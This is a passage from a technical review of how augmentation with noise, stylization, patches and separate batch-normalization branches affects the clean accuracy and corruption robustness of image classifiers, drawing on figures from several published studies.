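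If so, noise training with one set of normalization layers lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points relative to flips and crops, or by 1.7 points relative to Cutout. The two-branch network beats both baselines. Its main branch uses Cutout, so the fairer comparison is with the 94.9% Cutout baseline, which it exceeds by 0.3 points.

The second set of layers may not deserve most of the credit. Adding the main branch also gave the network images without noise, and in the noise experiment Merchant and colleagues did not test those images with a single set of layers. They did so for RandAugment:

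| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One RandAugment batch | 95.8% |
| Two RandAugment batches, one set of layers | 95.8% |
| Two RandAugment batches, two sets of layers | 95.8% |
| RandAugment and weak batches, one set of layers | 96.1% |
| The same, with separate statistics but shared γ and β | 96.1% |
| The same, with fully separate layers | 96.3% |

Weakly augmented images alone gave 0.3 points of the 0.5-point gain, and the second set of normalization layers gave the other 0.2. Neither doubling the number of images per step nor adding a second set of layers when both branches received the same kind of image made a difference. If noise follows the same pattern, most of its 2.0-point gain came from the noise-free images. But noise may conflict with clean images more than RandAugment does, which would make separate layers more important.

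### How two sets of layers resolve a conflict

The earlier example with two features, shape and texture, shows why separate layers could help. The best weight on texture was 1 for clean images and 0.1 for noisy ones. A normalization layer multiplies each feature by its own scale γ, so the main set of layers can use γ = 1 for texture and the auxiliary set can use γ = 0.1. Both sets can share the rest of the classifier, which adds the two features and takes the sign.

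Separate statistics alone produce a weaker version of this effect. In the example, texture has variance 2 in clean images and 11 in noisy ones. Dividing texture by each branch's own standard deviation multiplies noisy texture by √(2/11) ≈ 0.43 relative to clean texture, so the network gives it less weight even when γ is the same for both branches. But the data determine this factor, and it is too large to reach the ideal weight of 0.1.

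The table assumes that half of the training images are noisy and that training finds the scales with the best average accuracy.

| Normalization layers | Clean images, main layers | Noisy images, auxiliary layers | Noisy images, main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 88.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Separate statistics, shared γ | 91.0% | 84.3% | 78.9% |
| Separate γ | 92.1% | 85.3% | 72.7% |

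(With one shared set there are no distinct main and auxiliary layers, so both noisy columns show the same figure.)

The example also makes a general point about separate scales and shifts. Once training is over, a normalization layer computes a simple linear function of each feature,

y = ax + b, with a = γ / √(σ² + ε) and b = β − aμ.

Separate values of γ and β can produce any difference in a and b that separate values of μ and σ² can. The reverse does not hold in practice, because the images determine μ and σ², while the optimizer can adjust γ and β to lower the loss. Separate scales and shifts should therefore help at least as much as separate statistics.

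### Corrupted images on the main branch

The last column of the example shows the drawback of this arrangement. When noisy images go through the main layers, the classifier relies on texture as if the images were clean. A deployed network has this problem because the type of image it receives is usually unknown. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) raises the same objection to separate layers for adversarial images, since there is no oracle to determine which layers to use.

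Merchant and colleagues measured the downside of separate normalization layers by testing the main branch on corrupted images. Lower scores are better in this table, and the ImageNet-C scores are relative to AlexNet's errors.

| | Flips and crops | RandAugment, one set of layers | RandAugment and weak images, main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28-2 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28-10 | 24.4 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
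| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 77.5 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-28-2 gained 0.5 points of clean accuracy, but its error on corrupted images rose by 3.2 points. That error was still much lower than for the network trained with flips and crops, so the main branch kept about three-quarters of RandAugment's benefit. On ImageNet, the main branch improved on both clean and corrupted images. AdvProp's main layers also gave lower error on corrupted images than ordinary training did, with EfficientNet-B0's mCE falling from 70.7 to 66.2. The shared weights evidently retain some robustness without the auxiliary layers.

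Averaging the two branches' predictions can avoid the choice between them. Each test image goes through the network twice, and the final probabilities are

p = (1 − λ) · p_main + λ · p_auxiliary.

λ ranges from 0, which uses only the main branch, to 1, which uses only the auxiliary branch. Merchant and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 kept an improvement in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without sacrificing robustness. On ImageNet, averaging raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the corruption score by 2.4. However, averaging doubles the computation for every prediction. It also tends to help for reasons unrelated to normalization, as Saikia and colleagues' pairs of networks showed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from having two different sets of normalization layers.

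In tests with wave patterns, the main branch was very sensitive to high-frequency waves, while the auxiliary branch was more robust overall. This fits the idea that the main branch makes more use of fine detail. When Merchant and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test images, RandAugment-trained networks reached their best accuracy with less fine detail than networks trained without augmentation, and the two-branch network was in between. They suggest that better use of high frequencies could explain the two-branch network's higher clean accuracy, although they tested this on only 500 images.

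### Separate statistics or separate scales and shifts

In the ablation with RandAugment, separate statistics alone left accuracy at 96.1%, and it rose to 96.3% only when each branch also had its own γ and β. This contradicts the usual justification for a second set of layers, which is that one set cannot estimate the statistics of two different kinds of image. The 0.2-point difference is small, but each figure is a mean over 10 runs, so it is probably not due to chance.

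Experiments with adversarial images support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that in hybrid training, which uses both clean and adversarial images, separate scales and shifts mattered more than separate statistics. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reports high accuracy on both kinds of image when they share batch statistics but have separate scales and shifts.

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, seem to disagree. Their method, DAJAT, combines adversarial training with strong augmentation. It gives one set of layers to images with flips and crops and another to images that also went through AutoAugment. Clean and adversarial versions of the same image share a set. Addepalli and colleagues report that the method works well when only the statistics or only the scales and shifts are separate.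 Their ablation used a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Normalization layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 89.08% | 53.86% |
| Separate statistics only | 88.61% | 56.91% |
| Separate γ and β only | 88.86% | 57.01% |
| Both separate | 88.90% | 57.22% |

Either kind of separation alone raised accuracy under attack by about 3 points, but clean accuracy barely changed and was highest with a single shared set. In both studies, then, separate statistics alone did not improve clean accuracy. Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from measuring different things.

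They do differ on separate scales and shifts, which gained 0.2 points of clean accuracy in one study and none in the other. The settings may explain this. DAJAT trains on adversarial versions of every image, and it also uses a consistency loss, which pulls the predictions for differently augmented copies together. That loss can make up for shared layers. In another of Addepalli and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on three AutoAugment copies of each image along with the simpler one:

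| | Shared layers | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without the consistency loss | 75.64% | 85.31% |
| Clean accuracy with the consistency loss | 86.68% | 86.67% |

Separate layers raised clean accuracy by almost 10 points when training did not include the consistency loss, but made no difference when it did. However, the network with shared layers and no consistency loss had only 4.20% accuracy under attack, so its training had largely failed. The 10-point gain shows that separate layers can stabilize adversarial training, and the gain is likely to be smaller when training with noise.

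### Evidence that statistics can matter

In the DAJAT study, Addepalli and colleagues also took the network with separate statistics and shared scales and shifts, and classified clean images with the statistics from the AutoAugment branch instead of those from the flip-and-crop branch. Accuracy fell from 88.61% to 78.69%, with no other change to the network. Statistics from augmented images can therefore cause a large drop in clean accuracy by themselves, at least in an adversarially trained network.

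Yet the network with one shared set reached 89.08%. It had trained with mixed statistics, and its weights had apparently adjusted to them. So a network may depend heavily on the statistics it trained with but not need separate statistics for clean and augmented images. This would explain why swapping statistics after training can greatly reduce accuracy, while separating them during training often helps little.

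Only one result points clearly to a benefit for clean accuracy from separate statistics alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Auxiliary Training*, trained on clean images and on copies altered by Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, rotation, or changes in contrast and brightness. Their "selective batch normalization" computes separate batch statistics for clean and altered images and updates the running statistics only with clean ones. All images share γ and β. The method has several other parts:

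- Clean images go to the network's main output layer, while each kind of altered image has its own, more elaborate output network.
- A penalty encourages these outputs to agree with the main one.
- Late in training, a further penalty pulls the weights of the output layers together, and only the main one remains at the end.
- The loss on each kind of altered image has a weight of 0.05, against 1 for clean images.

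On CIFAR-10, plain augmentation with the altered images lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.75% to 93.53%, while the full method raised it to 96.02%. On ImageNet, the full method raised accuracy from 69.21% to 69.94% for a ResNet-18 and from 73.17% to 74.14% for a ResNet-34. The low weight on altered images probably helps protect clean accuracy, but it cannot by itself explain a gain.

On CIFAR-100, Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

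| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.09% |
| Full method | 79.47% |
| Without selective normalization | 76.37% |
| Without the attention part of the extra output networks | 77.50% |
| Without pulling the output weights together | 78.32% |
| Without the agreement penalty | 78.44% |

Removing selective normalization lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, more than removing any other part, and left the network less accurate than one trained ordinarily. Corruption error rose only from 69.34 to 69.52. Separate statistics seem to have protected clean accuracy here without separate scales and shifts.

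This need not contradict the result with RandAugment and Cutout. Noise and blur may change the features' variances more than those augmentations do, and separate statistics alone helped clean accuracy in the two-feature example because the variances were so different. The separate output networks may also have handled part of the conflict that separate scales and shifts would otherwise resolve. An experiment with Gaussian noise on one branch, ordinary output layers, and each kind of separation tested alone would settle this. For now, the safest choice is to separate both the statistics and the scales and shifts, which adds almost no overhead.

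### AugMax and a mixed normalization layer

AugMix chooses its blending proportions at random. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for the proportions that raise the network's training loss the most. The alterations are still ordinary, so the images can look much like AugMix images, but the adversarial choice of proportions makes them harder to classify. AugMax also uses a consistency loss.

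Because these images vary so much, Wang and colleagues designed a layer called DuBIN (dual batch-and-instance normalization), which splits the features in half. One half goes through main and auxiliary batch normalization, as in AdvProp. The other goes through instance normalization, which rescales each feature of each image by that image's own mean and variance. The layer then rejoins the halves. Instance normalization removes some of the differences between individual images, and in the layers Wang and colleagues examined, it reduced the variance left for batch normalization to handle.

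The clean accuracies of ResNet-18 networks are mixed:

| | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMax with DuBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.56% | 95.79% | 95.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 78.23% | 78.69% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.64% | 61.79% | 62.21% |
| ImageNet | 69.83% | 68.06% | 67.62% |

AugMax raised clean accuracy slightly on the three small datasets but lowered it by 2.2 points on ImageNet, despite the separate layers. Many other augmentations show the same contrast between small and large datasets. The separate layers may have made the drop smaller, but the study's comparison of normalization layers reports only accuracy on corrupted images.

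That comparison provides little evidence that separate batch normalization helps by itself. With AugMix on CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images was 64.56% with ordinary batch normalization, 64.07% with two sets of batch-normalization layers, and 65.02% with DuBIN, which combines separate batch normalization with instance normalization. These are means over three seeds with standard deviations of up to 0.58 points, so the differences are modest. The two techniques seem to help only when combined, if at all, since instance normalization without separate layers gave 63.94%.

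### Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

Vaish and colleagues applied the two-branch design to frequency perturbations. In Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), images with added waves go through the auxiliary layers, and images with ordinary or other visual augmentation go through the main ones. The training loss is the average of the two branches' cross-entropy losses. For ResNets, the method uses the DuBIN layer, and only the main branch remains at test time. AFA draws the waves at random instead of searching for harmful images, as AdvProp and AugMax do. Training therefore takes less computation than with those methods, but still about twice as much as standard training.

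Vaish and colleagues compared this design with ResNet-18 networks that put the wave-altered images through the main layers and had no auxiliary branch:

| Clean accuracy | No waves | Waves, no auxiliary branch | Waves on the auxiliary branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 92.36% | 94.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.27% | 72.34% | 77.91% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.56% | 59.04% | 62.52% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 66.7% | 68.2% |

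Without the auxiliary branch, augmenting with waves lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 5.9 points. With the branch, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points on the other datasets. The 1.0-point drop was on TinyImageNet, measured from a baseline of 63.56%. Vaish and colleagues also give a TinyImageNet baseline of 61.64%, which would turn the drop into a gain of 0.9 points. That lower baseline matches the figure for AugMax's ordinary network, so it probably comes from the AugMax study, and 63.56% is the better comparison.

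The auxiliary branch clearly helps, but the experiment does not show that the normalization layers are the reason. Removing the branch seems to have also removed the images without waves and their loss term. The networks with an auxiliary branch also used DuBIN, so instance normalization may have contributed. A better control would be a network with one set of normalization layers, trained on both kinds of image. In the RandAugment experiment, such a network got more than half of the gain.

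Results on ImageNet also vary with the architecture. AFA lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.7 points but raised a ResNet-50's from 75.6% to 76.5%.

### Transformers without a second set of layers

The transformers that Vaish and colleagues tested used layer normalization and had no parallel normalization layers, so ordinary and wave-altered images passed through the same parameters, including γ and β. In these models, the auxiliary branch consisted only of the extra batch of images and its term in the loss.

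Clean accuracy still rose in most cases. The table shows ImageNet results for the Compact Convolutional Transformer. The PRIME method applies random visual alterations.

| Main augmentation | Without AFA | With AFA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| AugMix | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| PRIME | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 77.1% | 76.9% |

With standard augmentation, AFA also raised accuracy on corrupted images from 43.9% to 51.9%. So a transformer can become much more robust without separate layers or a loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, AFA lowered the same architecture's clean accuracy from 78.37% to 77.47%, while two other small transformers gained 0.9 and 1.4 points.

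Adding AFA to PRIME raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 3.0 points, which more than made up for the 2.8 points that PRIME alone had lost. This gain is surprisingly large for an augmentation that adds further distortions. One likely reason is that AFA adds its waves to the original images, not to PRIME's altered versions, and most of the waves are weak. Many of the extra images are therefore nearly clean, so AFA also makes the training data more like the test images. The gain could equally come from doubling the number of images that the network processes in each step. Merchant and colleagues found no benefit from such doubling on CIFAR-10, but nobody has run the same control for these transformers on ImageNet.

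## Mixing clean and augmented images in a batch or in one image

In the RandAugment experiment with two sets of normalization layers, more than half of the gain in clean accuracy came from adding weakly altered images to training. Keeping some images clean therefore improves clean accuracy by itself, without any change to the network. The open questions are how many clean images a network needs and whether a clean region in each image can replace whole clean images.

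### The mixed objective

Training on a mixture minimizes

loss = (1 − a) · L_clean + a · L_augmented,

where L_clean is the average cross-entropy on clean images, L_augmented is the average on altered copies with the same labels, and a is the mixture weight, between 0 and 1. Plain training has a = 0, and training on altered images alone has a = 1. One can set a by altering that share of the images in each batch, or by passing both versions of every image through the network and weighting the two losses. The objective is the same on average, but the second way takes about twice the computation per image.

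Some papers put a coefficient only on the noisy term. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019), for example, uses L_clean + α · L_noisy. Dividing this by 1 + α doesn't change which network weights minimize the loss, so the noisy share is a = α / (1 + α), and α = 1 gives an equal mixture. Adding k noisy copies of every image to the dataset gives a = k / (k + 1) if all images count equally, so a is about 67% with two copies and 95% with 21.

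If training minimized this objective exactly, raising a could never lower the clean part of the training loss or raise the augmented part, because a higher a gives errors on augmented images more weight relative to errors on clean ones. Accuracy on new clean images can still rise with a, since a network that has nearly memorized its clean training images may benefit from the extra variety.

In the earlier example with a shape feature and a texture feature, a classifier with one fixed weight on texture gains little from a small share a of noisy images. With 10% noisy images, the best weight is about 0.82, compared with 1 for clean data and 0.1 for noisy data. Accuracy on noisy data rises only from 72.7% to 74.3%, although 85.3% is possible, and clean accuracy falls from 92.1% to 92.0%.

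Alfadly and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early network, on data with a large share of noisy images, using 2, 6, 11 or 21 noisy copies of each image at several noise strengths. Clean accuracy tended to fall as the noise got stronger. The exception was weak noise with 21 copies on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where clean accuracy rose above that of plain training. With the larger AlexNet on CIFAR-10, noisy copies could not improve robustness without drastically lowering clean accuracy.

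Their alternative is to replace the noisy term with the loss of the network's average output,

ℓ(E[f(x + n)], y) instead of E[ℓ(f(x + n), y)],

where ℓ is the loss, f the network and n the noise. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the new term is never larger than the old one. It only requires the average output to be right and doesn't penalize scatter around that average. Alfadly and colleagues approximate the average with a formula and one extra pass, so the network never processes a noisy picture. Clean accuracy then fell more gently as the noise grew. For AlexNet it stayed within 1.68 points of plain training on CIFAR-10 and within 4.83 on CIFAR-100, which is still a considerable loss.

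### Half-noisy batches on ImageNet

The best-known result for an equal mixture is much more favourable. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. At their preferred σ of 0.5, the noise is strong enough to turn a mid-grey pixel value fully black or fully white about a third of the time.

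| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Noise at σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Noise at five levels, σ = 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise and stylized images | 74.9% | 52.2% | 49.2% |

ImageNet-C includes noise, so the 10-point gain in the second row overstates general robustness. Without the noise types, the gain is 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 11 points on glass blur and 10 on pixelation, but fell by 2 on fog.

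The learned noise in the table is adversarial. A small generator network adjusts the noise distribution to raise the classifier's loss, without taking the image as input. Half of each batch was clean in that experiment too. In the last row, only 25% of each batch was clean, with 30% stylized and 45% noisy, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.2 points. The smaller clean share or the stylization itself could have caused the drop.

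A loss of 0.2 points is too small to be reliable. Rusak and colleagues also tried learned noise with five sizes of generator, and clean accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 76.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged only from 49.5% to 51.1%. The 76.0% in the table comes from the size that did best. The plain network was also used as downloaded, without the 30 to 90 extra epochs that the noisy network got. It might have scored higher with the same extra training.

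Even so, the loss is clearly smaller than the 2.0 points that Yin and colleagues measured for noise on a ResNet-50. They trained their network from scratch, with noise on every image and a σ that changed from step to step. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

The single noise level is the easiest to rule out, because the network fine-tuned with five levels lost no clean accuracy. Using one level seems to help with other corruptions instead (47.1% against 45.2%), although that level was also stronger than any of the five.

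Including clean images in the batch is probably not enough by itself to prevent the loss of clean accuracy. Hermann and colleagues also added noise to only half of their images, and their ResNet-50 still lost 1.0 point. Rusak and colleagues report that training from random weights for 120 epochs gave worse results than fine-tuning, but they give no figures and do not say whether clean accuracy was lower.

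Their comparison on another architecture, Inception-v3, changes several things at once. Ford and colleagues had trained the model from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained version with half-noisy batches at σ = 0.4, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. The additional training probably contributed to this surprising 0.9-point gain.

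Pretraining seems to be the most important difference. Fine-tuning started at the low learning rate used at the end of the original training, which keeps the weights near a solution that already works on clean images. Results with the PRIME augmentation show a similar contrast. It lowered a transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 2.8 points in the experiments of Vaish and colleagues, but Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with it and reached 77.0%, up from 76.1%. Architecture and training schedule differ in this comparison too. The missing experiment is to fine-tune one pretrained network on different shares of noisy images, including 100%, and to train the plain network for just as long.

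### How many images to alter

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) corrupted 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (which sets random pixels to black or white) or blur, each at three strengths. The corrupted images replaced clean ones, so the training set stayed the same size. They trained a ResNet-18 ten times per setting.

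Most of the robustness came from augmenting the first 10 to 20% of the training images. With the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, which affected 20% of the pixels, accuracy on equally noisy test images rose from about 25% to about 91%. With the strongest blur, it rose from about 20% to above 80%. Accuracy levelled off once the share of augmented images passed about 10%.

Clean accuracy depended more on the kind of corruption and its strength. It stayed near 92% with mild salt-and-pepper noise and fell to about 91% with the strongest. Weak Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) left it fairly stable, while σ = 0.3 and 0.5 lowered it, especially at high shares. Blur lowered it most, and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report a drop of around 20% at the two higher strengths as the blurred share rose. This fits the explanation that corruption discards information, since blur removes fine detail.

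The two-feature classifier gained almost nothing from 10% noisy data because it had to give texture the same weight in every image. The ResNet-18, by contrast, achieved nearly all of the possible gain and lost little clean accuracy. It must have learned either features that work for both clean and noisy images or a way to process noisy images differently. Either would mean that most of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable in this setting.

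But the test images had the same corruption, at the same strength, as the training images. Handling one known kind of noise is much easier than handling the 15 types in a benchmark, and 10% may not be enough for that. The plain network's 92.89% is also well below what longer training reaches on CIFAR-10, so small losses might differ with a stronger baseline.

Modas tested higher shares of altered images with PRIME, which blends several randomly altered versions of a picture so that the result stays fairly close to the original. Modas added between 1 and 10 altered copies of every image to the dataset before training, so altered images made up 50% to 91% of the data, and cut the number of epochs to keep the total number of weight updates the same. At every share, clean accuracy was around 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and around 87% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 95.0% and 88.0% for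 plain training. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy on corrupted images was 65% with one copy and 67.2% with four. More copies also add variety, which may have offset the effect of the smaller clean share.

Modas separately varied the strength of the alterations by multiplying all of PRIME's strength settings by a common factor. Robustness peaked at a factor of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and about 1, the standard setting, on the ImageNet subset. Below the peak, stronger alterations raised accuracy on corrupted images and lowered it on clean ones. Above the peak, both declined slightly, so very strong augmentation lowers clean accuracy without adding robustness. PRIME's standard strength was already well past the peak on CIFAR-10. These networks trained for only 30 epochs, and a longer schedule might move the peak.

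The two studies suggest that augmentation strength matters more than the exact share of augmented images, as long as some images stay clean. If every training image is augmented, clean accuracy can drop sharply, as it did for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylized images.

### Noise in part of an image

Patch Gaussian, the method that Gontijo Lopes and colleagues propose, mixes clean and noisy pixels within one picture:

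1. Pick a random point inside the image as the centre of a square of width W. The square may extend past the edge.
2. Draw σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
3. Add Gaussian noise with that σ to the pixels inside the square, and clip the values to the range from 0 to 1.

A very large square gives ordinary full-image noise. A small square with very strong noise is close to Cutout, which blanks the square out. The settings chosen for CIFAR-10 were W = 25 on 32 × 32 images and a maximum σ of 1.0. Because the square often extends past the edge of the image, it covers about 40% of the image on average. For ImageNet, W was drawn at random up to 250 pixels, so the square covers roughly a quarter of a 224 × 224 image on average.

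The table gives clean accuracy and mCE relative to plain training (lower is better) for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, mCE | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 96.2% | 1.000 | 76.4% | 1.000 |
| Cutout | 96.8% | 1.265 | 76.2% | 1.007 |
| Noise on the whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 75.6% | 0.898 |
| Noise in a patch | 96.6% | 0.797 | 76.0% | 0.872 |

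On CIFAR-10, confining the noise to a patch turned a 2.1-point loss in clean accuracy into a 0.4-point gain and also made the network more robust, although the maximum σ was ten times higher than for full-image noise. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues wanted at least 96.5% clean accuracy, and when no setting reached that, they reported the one with the highest clean accuracy. The 94.1% for full-image noise is therefore the best it achieved in their search, so the selection rule does not explain the difference.

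Part of the gain probably comes from hiding a region of the image, as Cutout does, which forces the network to use the rest of the object. Cutout alone reached 96.8%, or 97.0% with the 16-pixel square used in earlier work, so patch noise scored 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than Cutout. Noise may therefore still reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the benefit of hiding part of the image offsetting the loss.

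On ImageNet, Cutout did not help ResNet-50, and patch noise lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points, half the loss from full-image noise. The phrase "without sacrificing accuracy" in the paper's title is therefore not quite true of this network. The size of the loss also depends on the minimum clean accuracy chosen for ResNet-50, 76.0%, which the reported network exactly meets. A milder setting might have lost less clean accuracy and gained less robustness. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its title and claims gains in both accuracy and robustness only for networks that are large relative to the dataset.

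When Gontijo Lopes and colleagues combined patch noise with AutoAugment and trained for 180 epochs, clean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.3% and mCE fell from 0.855 to 0.779. The patch width was fixed at 150 pixels, and the noise was weaker, with a maximum σ of 0.5.

The contrast was larger in object detection, where a network must also locate the objects. On clean images from the COCO dataset, the standard precision score was 33.2 with plain training, 29.3 with full-image noise and 34.2 with patch noise. On noisy images, the score was 26.1 with either kind of noise training and 11.6 with plain training.

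The patch-trained network probably keeps the features that detect fine detail because that detail stays useful in the clean part of every image. In tests with wave patterns, its first layer still responded to high frequencies, but they disturbed its final predictions less. It also did about as well as the plain network on images filtered to keep only fine detail, whereas the network trained on full-image noise did poorly. For these tests, however, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained the full-image network with a maximum σ of 1.0 instead of the selected 0.1 to make the contrast visible. Milder noise would presumably suppress less detail.

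### Several kinds of noise

Mixing different kinds of noise can also improve the exchange between clean accuracy and robustness. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, drew noise n whose size is limited by a p-norm,

‖n‖ₚ = (Σ |nᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where nᵢ is the change to one pixel value. The choice of p determines how the noise spreads over the picture. With p = 2 it resembles Gaussian noise. In the limit of infinite p, every value changes by an independent random amount between −ε and ε. For p = 0 the formula does not apply, and they instead set a share ε of the values to 0 or 1, much like salt-and-pepper noise.

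They compared single kinds of noise with random mixtures. In the mildest mixture, each group of eight images received noise chosen at random from nine values of p at five low strengths each. This lowered a DenseNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.39 points and its average error on corrupted images by 11.0 points. Using only p = 2 noise, at the weaker of two settings, lowered clean accuracy by 1.56 points and corruption error by only 2.4 points. The mixture also helped more with corruptions other than noise, lowering that error by 4.5 points, compared with 0.5 for p = 2 noise alone.

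The next table gives the results of adding this mild mixture to augmentations that raise clean accuracy, including Mixup, which averages two images and their labels.

| Clean accuracy, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 94.63% | 76.79% | 62.62% |
| Mixup | 95.36% | 77.84% | 64.87% |
| Mixup and noise | 95.08% | 77.16% | 64.73% |
| AugMix | 95.12% | 76.73% | 63.20% |
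| AugMix and noise | 94.92% | 75.70% | 62.92% |
| TrivialAugment | 95.57% | 79.96% | 65.54% |
| TrivialAugment and noise | 95.12% | 78.08% | 65.99% |

Whether noise lowers clean accuracy here depends on the baseline. TrivialAugment with noise gives higher clean accuracy than flips and crops on all three datasets. Compared with TrivialAugment alone, adding noise lowered accuracy by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.88 on CIFAR-100, but raised it by 0.45 on TinyImageNet. Siedel and colleagues say that representative results may require several runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

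The noise was also weak. On CIFAR, the strongest p = 2 noise in this mixture changes pixel values by a root mean square of only about 0.027, much less than the σ of 0.1 common in other studies. Adding the noise to TrivialAugment on CIFAR-100 also raised the error on corruptions other than noise from 33.25% to 37.82%, although it lowered the average corruption error from 37.85% to 36.36%.

### Stylized synthetic images

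Stylized images can be mixed with clean ones in the same way. In their 2025 work on stylized synthetic augmentation, Siedel and colleagues drew part of each batch from a million synthetic images made by a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They then stylized random shares of the original and synthetic images. Each epoch stayed the size of the original training set, so synthetic images replaced some of the real ones.

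When they also used TrivialAugment, the best synthetic share was about 50% on CIFAR and 60% on TinyImageNet. Synthetic pictures tolerated more stylization than real ones, perhaps because stylization hides their unrealistic textures. With 70% synthetic pictures on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy peaked when they stylized 40% of the synthetic pictures, and robustness peaked at 50%. The best share for robustness was generally higher than the best share for clean accuracy, and they chose settings that maximized the mean of the two measures.

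The table shows accuracy on clean and corrupted images for a WideResNet-28-4 trained with flips and crops in every case.

| Added to flips and crops | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.43% | 48.84% | 61.95% | 24.61% |
| Stylization | 78.94% | 62.27% | 64.21% | 34.82% |
| Synthetic pictures | 80.26% | 51.96% | 73.37% | 33.74% |
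| Synthetic pictures and stylization | 81.25% | 63.69% | 73.09% | 39.23% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85% | 65.87% | 67.99% | 39.40% |
| TrivialAugment and stylization | 82.09% | 70.10% | 68.10% | 44.41% |
| TrivialAugment and synthetic pictures | 82.27% | 67.10% | 73.72% | 45.57% |
| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% | 73.07% | 48.00% |

Stylization alone raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on TinyImageNet. In Yoo and Yoon's comparison, StyleAug lowered it by 26 and 14 points on the same datasets. The style-transfer methods and training recipes differ, but much of this reversal plausibly comes from leaving some pictures unstylized. Stylizing each picture anew during training also adds variety.

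The synthetic pictures raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than 11 points. Much of that gain may come from extra data, because the model that generated them was trained on ImageNet, which has far more pictures than TinyImageNet's 100,000. When stylization was added to training that already included synthetic pictures, it lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet by 0.3 points without TrivialAugment and by 0.65 with it, but still gave small gains on CIFAR-100. Each figure is the best of three runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

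Adding patches of noise and randomly erased regions to the full combination lowered clean accuracy again, by 0.21 points on CIFAR-10, 0.48 on CIFAR-100 and 1.27 on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.03 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.23 on CIFAR-100 but fell by 0.76 on TinyImageNet.

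## Ordering clean and augmented training in time

The mixtures in the previous section stay the same throughout training. A model can also train on clean and augmented images in separate phases, and the order of those phases can change the result even if the total data are the same.

For a very simple model, only the last phase of training matters. When the classifier with a shape and a texture feature trains on noisy data, its weight on texture settles at 0.1. If it then trains on clean data for long enough, the weight returns to 1, and the classifier ends up exactly as if it had never trained on noise.

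Many weight settings let a deep network fit its training images about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. An early phase can therefore leave features that survive later training. The last phase has the most influence on the decision boundary between classes and on batch normalization's running statistics, which mostly describe the most recent batches. Ending on clean images should therefore help clean accuracy, but how much robustness remains is less obvious.

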